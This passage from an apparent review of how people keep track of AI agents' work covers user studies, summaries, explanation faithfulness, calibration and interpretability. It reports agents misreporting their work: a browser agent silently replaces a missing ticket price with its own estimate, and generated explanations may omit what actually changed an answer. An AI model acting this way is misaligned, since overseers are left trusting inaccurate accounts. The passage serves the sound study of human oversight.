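Part of this is a real benefit, because the assistant adapted its answers to the preferences it had asked about. People in the other group got randomly chosen options, so they had more reason to want changes. Some of them may have sent back a faulty answer because they disliked it, without noticing the fault.

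More worryingly, people in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often when the assistant had asked about the topic, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. After saying whether they would install the lock themselves, people apparently assumed that the assistant had dealt with installation, including the deadline.

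The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Aporia's users better understood what their program did, while Zheng and colleagues measured whether people caught a planted mistake. A coding agent that asks good questions could both improve a person's understanding of the design and make them less inclined to inspect it. Showing the fixed requirements next to each answer might reduce the second effect, but this would need testing.

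### Summaries during and after the work

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window that, while the agent is still running, lists decisions it has made without being asked. Sixteen people worked with and without it. With Sidecar they felt more involved and switched away less, and they noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. Their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the main task. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the hardest to use, which is a reason to keep Level 3 messages close to the next decision.

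Most of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) did not want constant reports from the agent. Eleven preferred it to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). A weakness of milestone check-ins is that the agent has no reason to warn the user about a bug that causes no visible error.

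Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several ways of summarising the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one study, 12 people used three designs to judge the agent's finished answers. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

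People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process frequently was reasonable, but the agent had carried out one step incorrectly, which an overview of the steps doesn't show.

The researchers then combined the specification with the full log and compared it with the log alone, using 12 new people:

| | Log alone | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
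| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the improvements in accuracy and speed could both be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported. One likely cause is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met also got a tick. A summary drawn only from an agent's account can look like independent evidence to the overseer even though it isn't.

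### A ticket price that the agent made up

In the first of these studies, people asked the browser agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate without being asked to. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

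A small guess like this can reverse the answer. Suppose that an adult ticket costs $40, passes for the whole family cost $410, and the younger child goes free. If the agent estimates the older child's ticket at $30, four visits cost

4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440

and the passes save $30. If the real price is $20, four visits cost $400 and the passes lose $10.

The participants who did not notice the agent's guess could see a total and a long log of steps. At Level 1, they did not know that the search for the child's price had failed. At Level 2, they did not know that the agent had treated an estimate as a price. A useful Level 3 message would have been that the passes save money only if the child's ticket costs more than $22.50. Somebody who remembered roughly what they had paid last time could then have judged whether the passes were worth buying without reading the log.

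The three people who noticed the guess still did not reach the right answer, because they also needed the missing price. The agent could have asked for it, and several participants said they would have welcomed more questions.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The Minecraft robot's decision tree showed the rules that its program was running, so the explanation could not differ from the cause of the behaviour. RescueBot did go to the closest unsearched area when it gave that as its reason. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is more text that the model has generated. It may describe what led to the action, or it may only be a plausible account of why somebody might have acted that way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the behaviour. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, citing several earlier works, warn that generated explanations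 may not be faithful.

It is hard to judge whether a model's explanation is faithful by reading it, but researchers can test this by changing something and seeing whether the explanation changes too. For example, they might give a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a note attached to each that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer on 40 questions and doesn't mention the note in 30 of those explanations, those 30 have left out what apparently changed the answer. The researchers would also have to repeat the questions without the note, since a model can change its answer by chance. Even an explanation that mentions the note may not be faithful, because it may omit something else that affected the answer.

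How much this matters depends on how the overseer wants to use the reason. If an agent explains that it hid reviewers' names because reviews are anonymous, the programmer can check the conference's rules, regardless of how the model made its decision. RoboLeader's reasons helped people similarly, by naming a hazard they could look up.

The stated reason may not help an overseer predict what the agent will do next. If the agent hid the names only because a similar program in its training data hid them, it may show them on the next page, where that program showed them. An overseer who relies on the stated reason will expect the names to stay hidden. An unfaithful Level 2 message can therefore damage the person's Level 3 SA even when all its claims about the conference are true.

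### Whether an agent can predict its own success

An agent's reported confidence is a Level 3 message, and it should first be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the tasks given a 90% chance of success should succeed. It should also help people decide which tasks to check. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks. If it reports 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but people can't tell from its reports which tasks to check. A more useful agent might report 95% for 60 tasks, of which 57 succeed, and 33% for the other 40, of which 13 succeed. A person who checked only those 40 would find 27 of the 30 failures.

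The chance of an error grows with the number of stages in a job. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of five stages right, and the stages are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the agent truthfully reported "90% confident" after each stage, the programmer would get much too favourable a picture of the whole job.

The stages are rarely independent, because later code builds on earlier mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests for this problem by having coding agents add a series of features to the same program, and it separates defects carried forward from those that later edits introduce. It also records whether the agents recognise their own failures and whether their own tests provide reliable evidence. The ten agents it compares include ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

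An agent's own tests are weak evidence that its code is correct. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement, it will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its code will pass. Aporia's tests are a little more reliable because they start from a decision the programmer made.

Psychologists use the term metacognition for the ability to monitor one's own thinking, including judging how likely one is to be right. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) review attempts to measure it in language models in *AI Awareness*. They treat it as a function that can be tested, leaving aside whether a model has subjective experience. They describe it as rudimentary in current systems and warn that test results can depend on how a question is worded or whether the test material was in the model's training data. Some researchers they cite think that apparent self-knowledge may be sophisticated pattern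 recognition. Even if so, an overseer could use a model's confidence figures if they were accurate, but figures that change when someone rephrases the request are of little use.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could provide a check that does not depend on what the model writes. One technique, concept activation testing, works roughly as follows:

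1. Researchers choose a concept, such as "the price is missing", and collect examples with and without it.
2. They run the examples through the model and look for a pattern of internal activity that separates the two sets.
3. They measure how much the model's output would change if its activity moved further along that pattern.

If the pattern for a missing price were active while the aquarium agent reported finding every price, the overseer would have a reason to check the prices first. The third step matters because a model may contain information it does not use.

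Like SAGAT, the method is limited to what the researchers thought to ask about. A pattern they find with ticket prices may not work for delivery dates. Ordinary users also cannot see inside most commercial models, so the developer would have to run the check and report the result.

A simpler way to check many Level 1 claims independently is to have a separate program read the contents of the shopping cart or run the tests, then display the result beside the agent's report. Internal evidence is more valuable for reasons and expectations, which leave no external record to check.

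### Measuring the agent's side of shared awareness

Shared SA requires some knowledge of what the agent has perceived, understood and projected, which researchers have seldom measured. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, propose to assess it at the same three levels as a person's. In their account, an AI system's SA consists of:

- the facts about the task and the person that it has registered
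- its internal model of the task and of what the person wants
- its expectations about future events and the trade-offs between aims.

They suggest different evidence for each level. At Level 1, researchers could use summaries of the inputs the system attended to, or methods that estimate how much each input affected the output. At Level 2, they could use concept activation testing, or see how the result changes when they alter one condition. At Level 3, they could record how far ahead the system plans, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises its forecast.

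Their most useful idea is projection congruence, the degree to which a person and an AI system expect similar futures and give competing aims similar weight. They want to compare whole ranges of expected outcomes instead of single predictions, but leave the choice of measure open. One simple possibility is to add up the probability that the two forecasts have in common:

| Outcome for the conference website | Programmer | Agent | In common |
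|---|---|---|---|
| Works today | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Needs another day | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Breaks existing pages | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The programmer and the agent both think the website is at least as likely to work today as to need another day, so asking only for the most likely outcome might miss their disagreement. The table shows that the agent thinks the risk of breaking something is twice as high as the programmer does, which the programmer would want to know before going home. It does not show how they weigh that risk against finishing on time, so they could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

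Agreement between a person and an agent may also not last. Lou and colleagues point out that an agent can revise its plan during a job, and that a software update or its memory of earlier sessions can change how it behaves in the next session. They therefore recommend repeated measurement. They also warn that the person may gradually lose the ability to oversee the work while still agreeing with the agent.

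The proposal is a commentary, and it presents the choice of measures as research questions. Experiments have so far covered parts of it. *FeatureArc* examines whether agents working without a human partner recognise their failures. Kasibatla and colleagues compared programmers' beliefs with the finished code, which shows what the agent did but not what it expected. For a direct test, researchers could ask a coding agent and its programmer the same questions, as they could have done with RescueBot and its partner. Because the agent's answers would be generated text, the researchers would have to compare them with what the agent did next.
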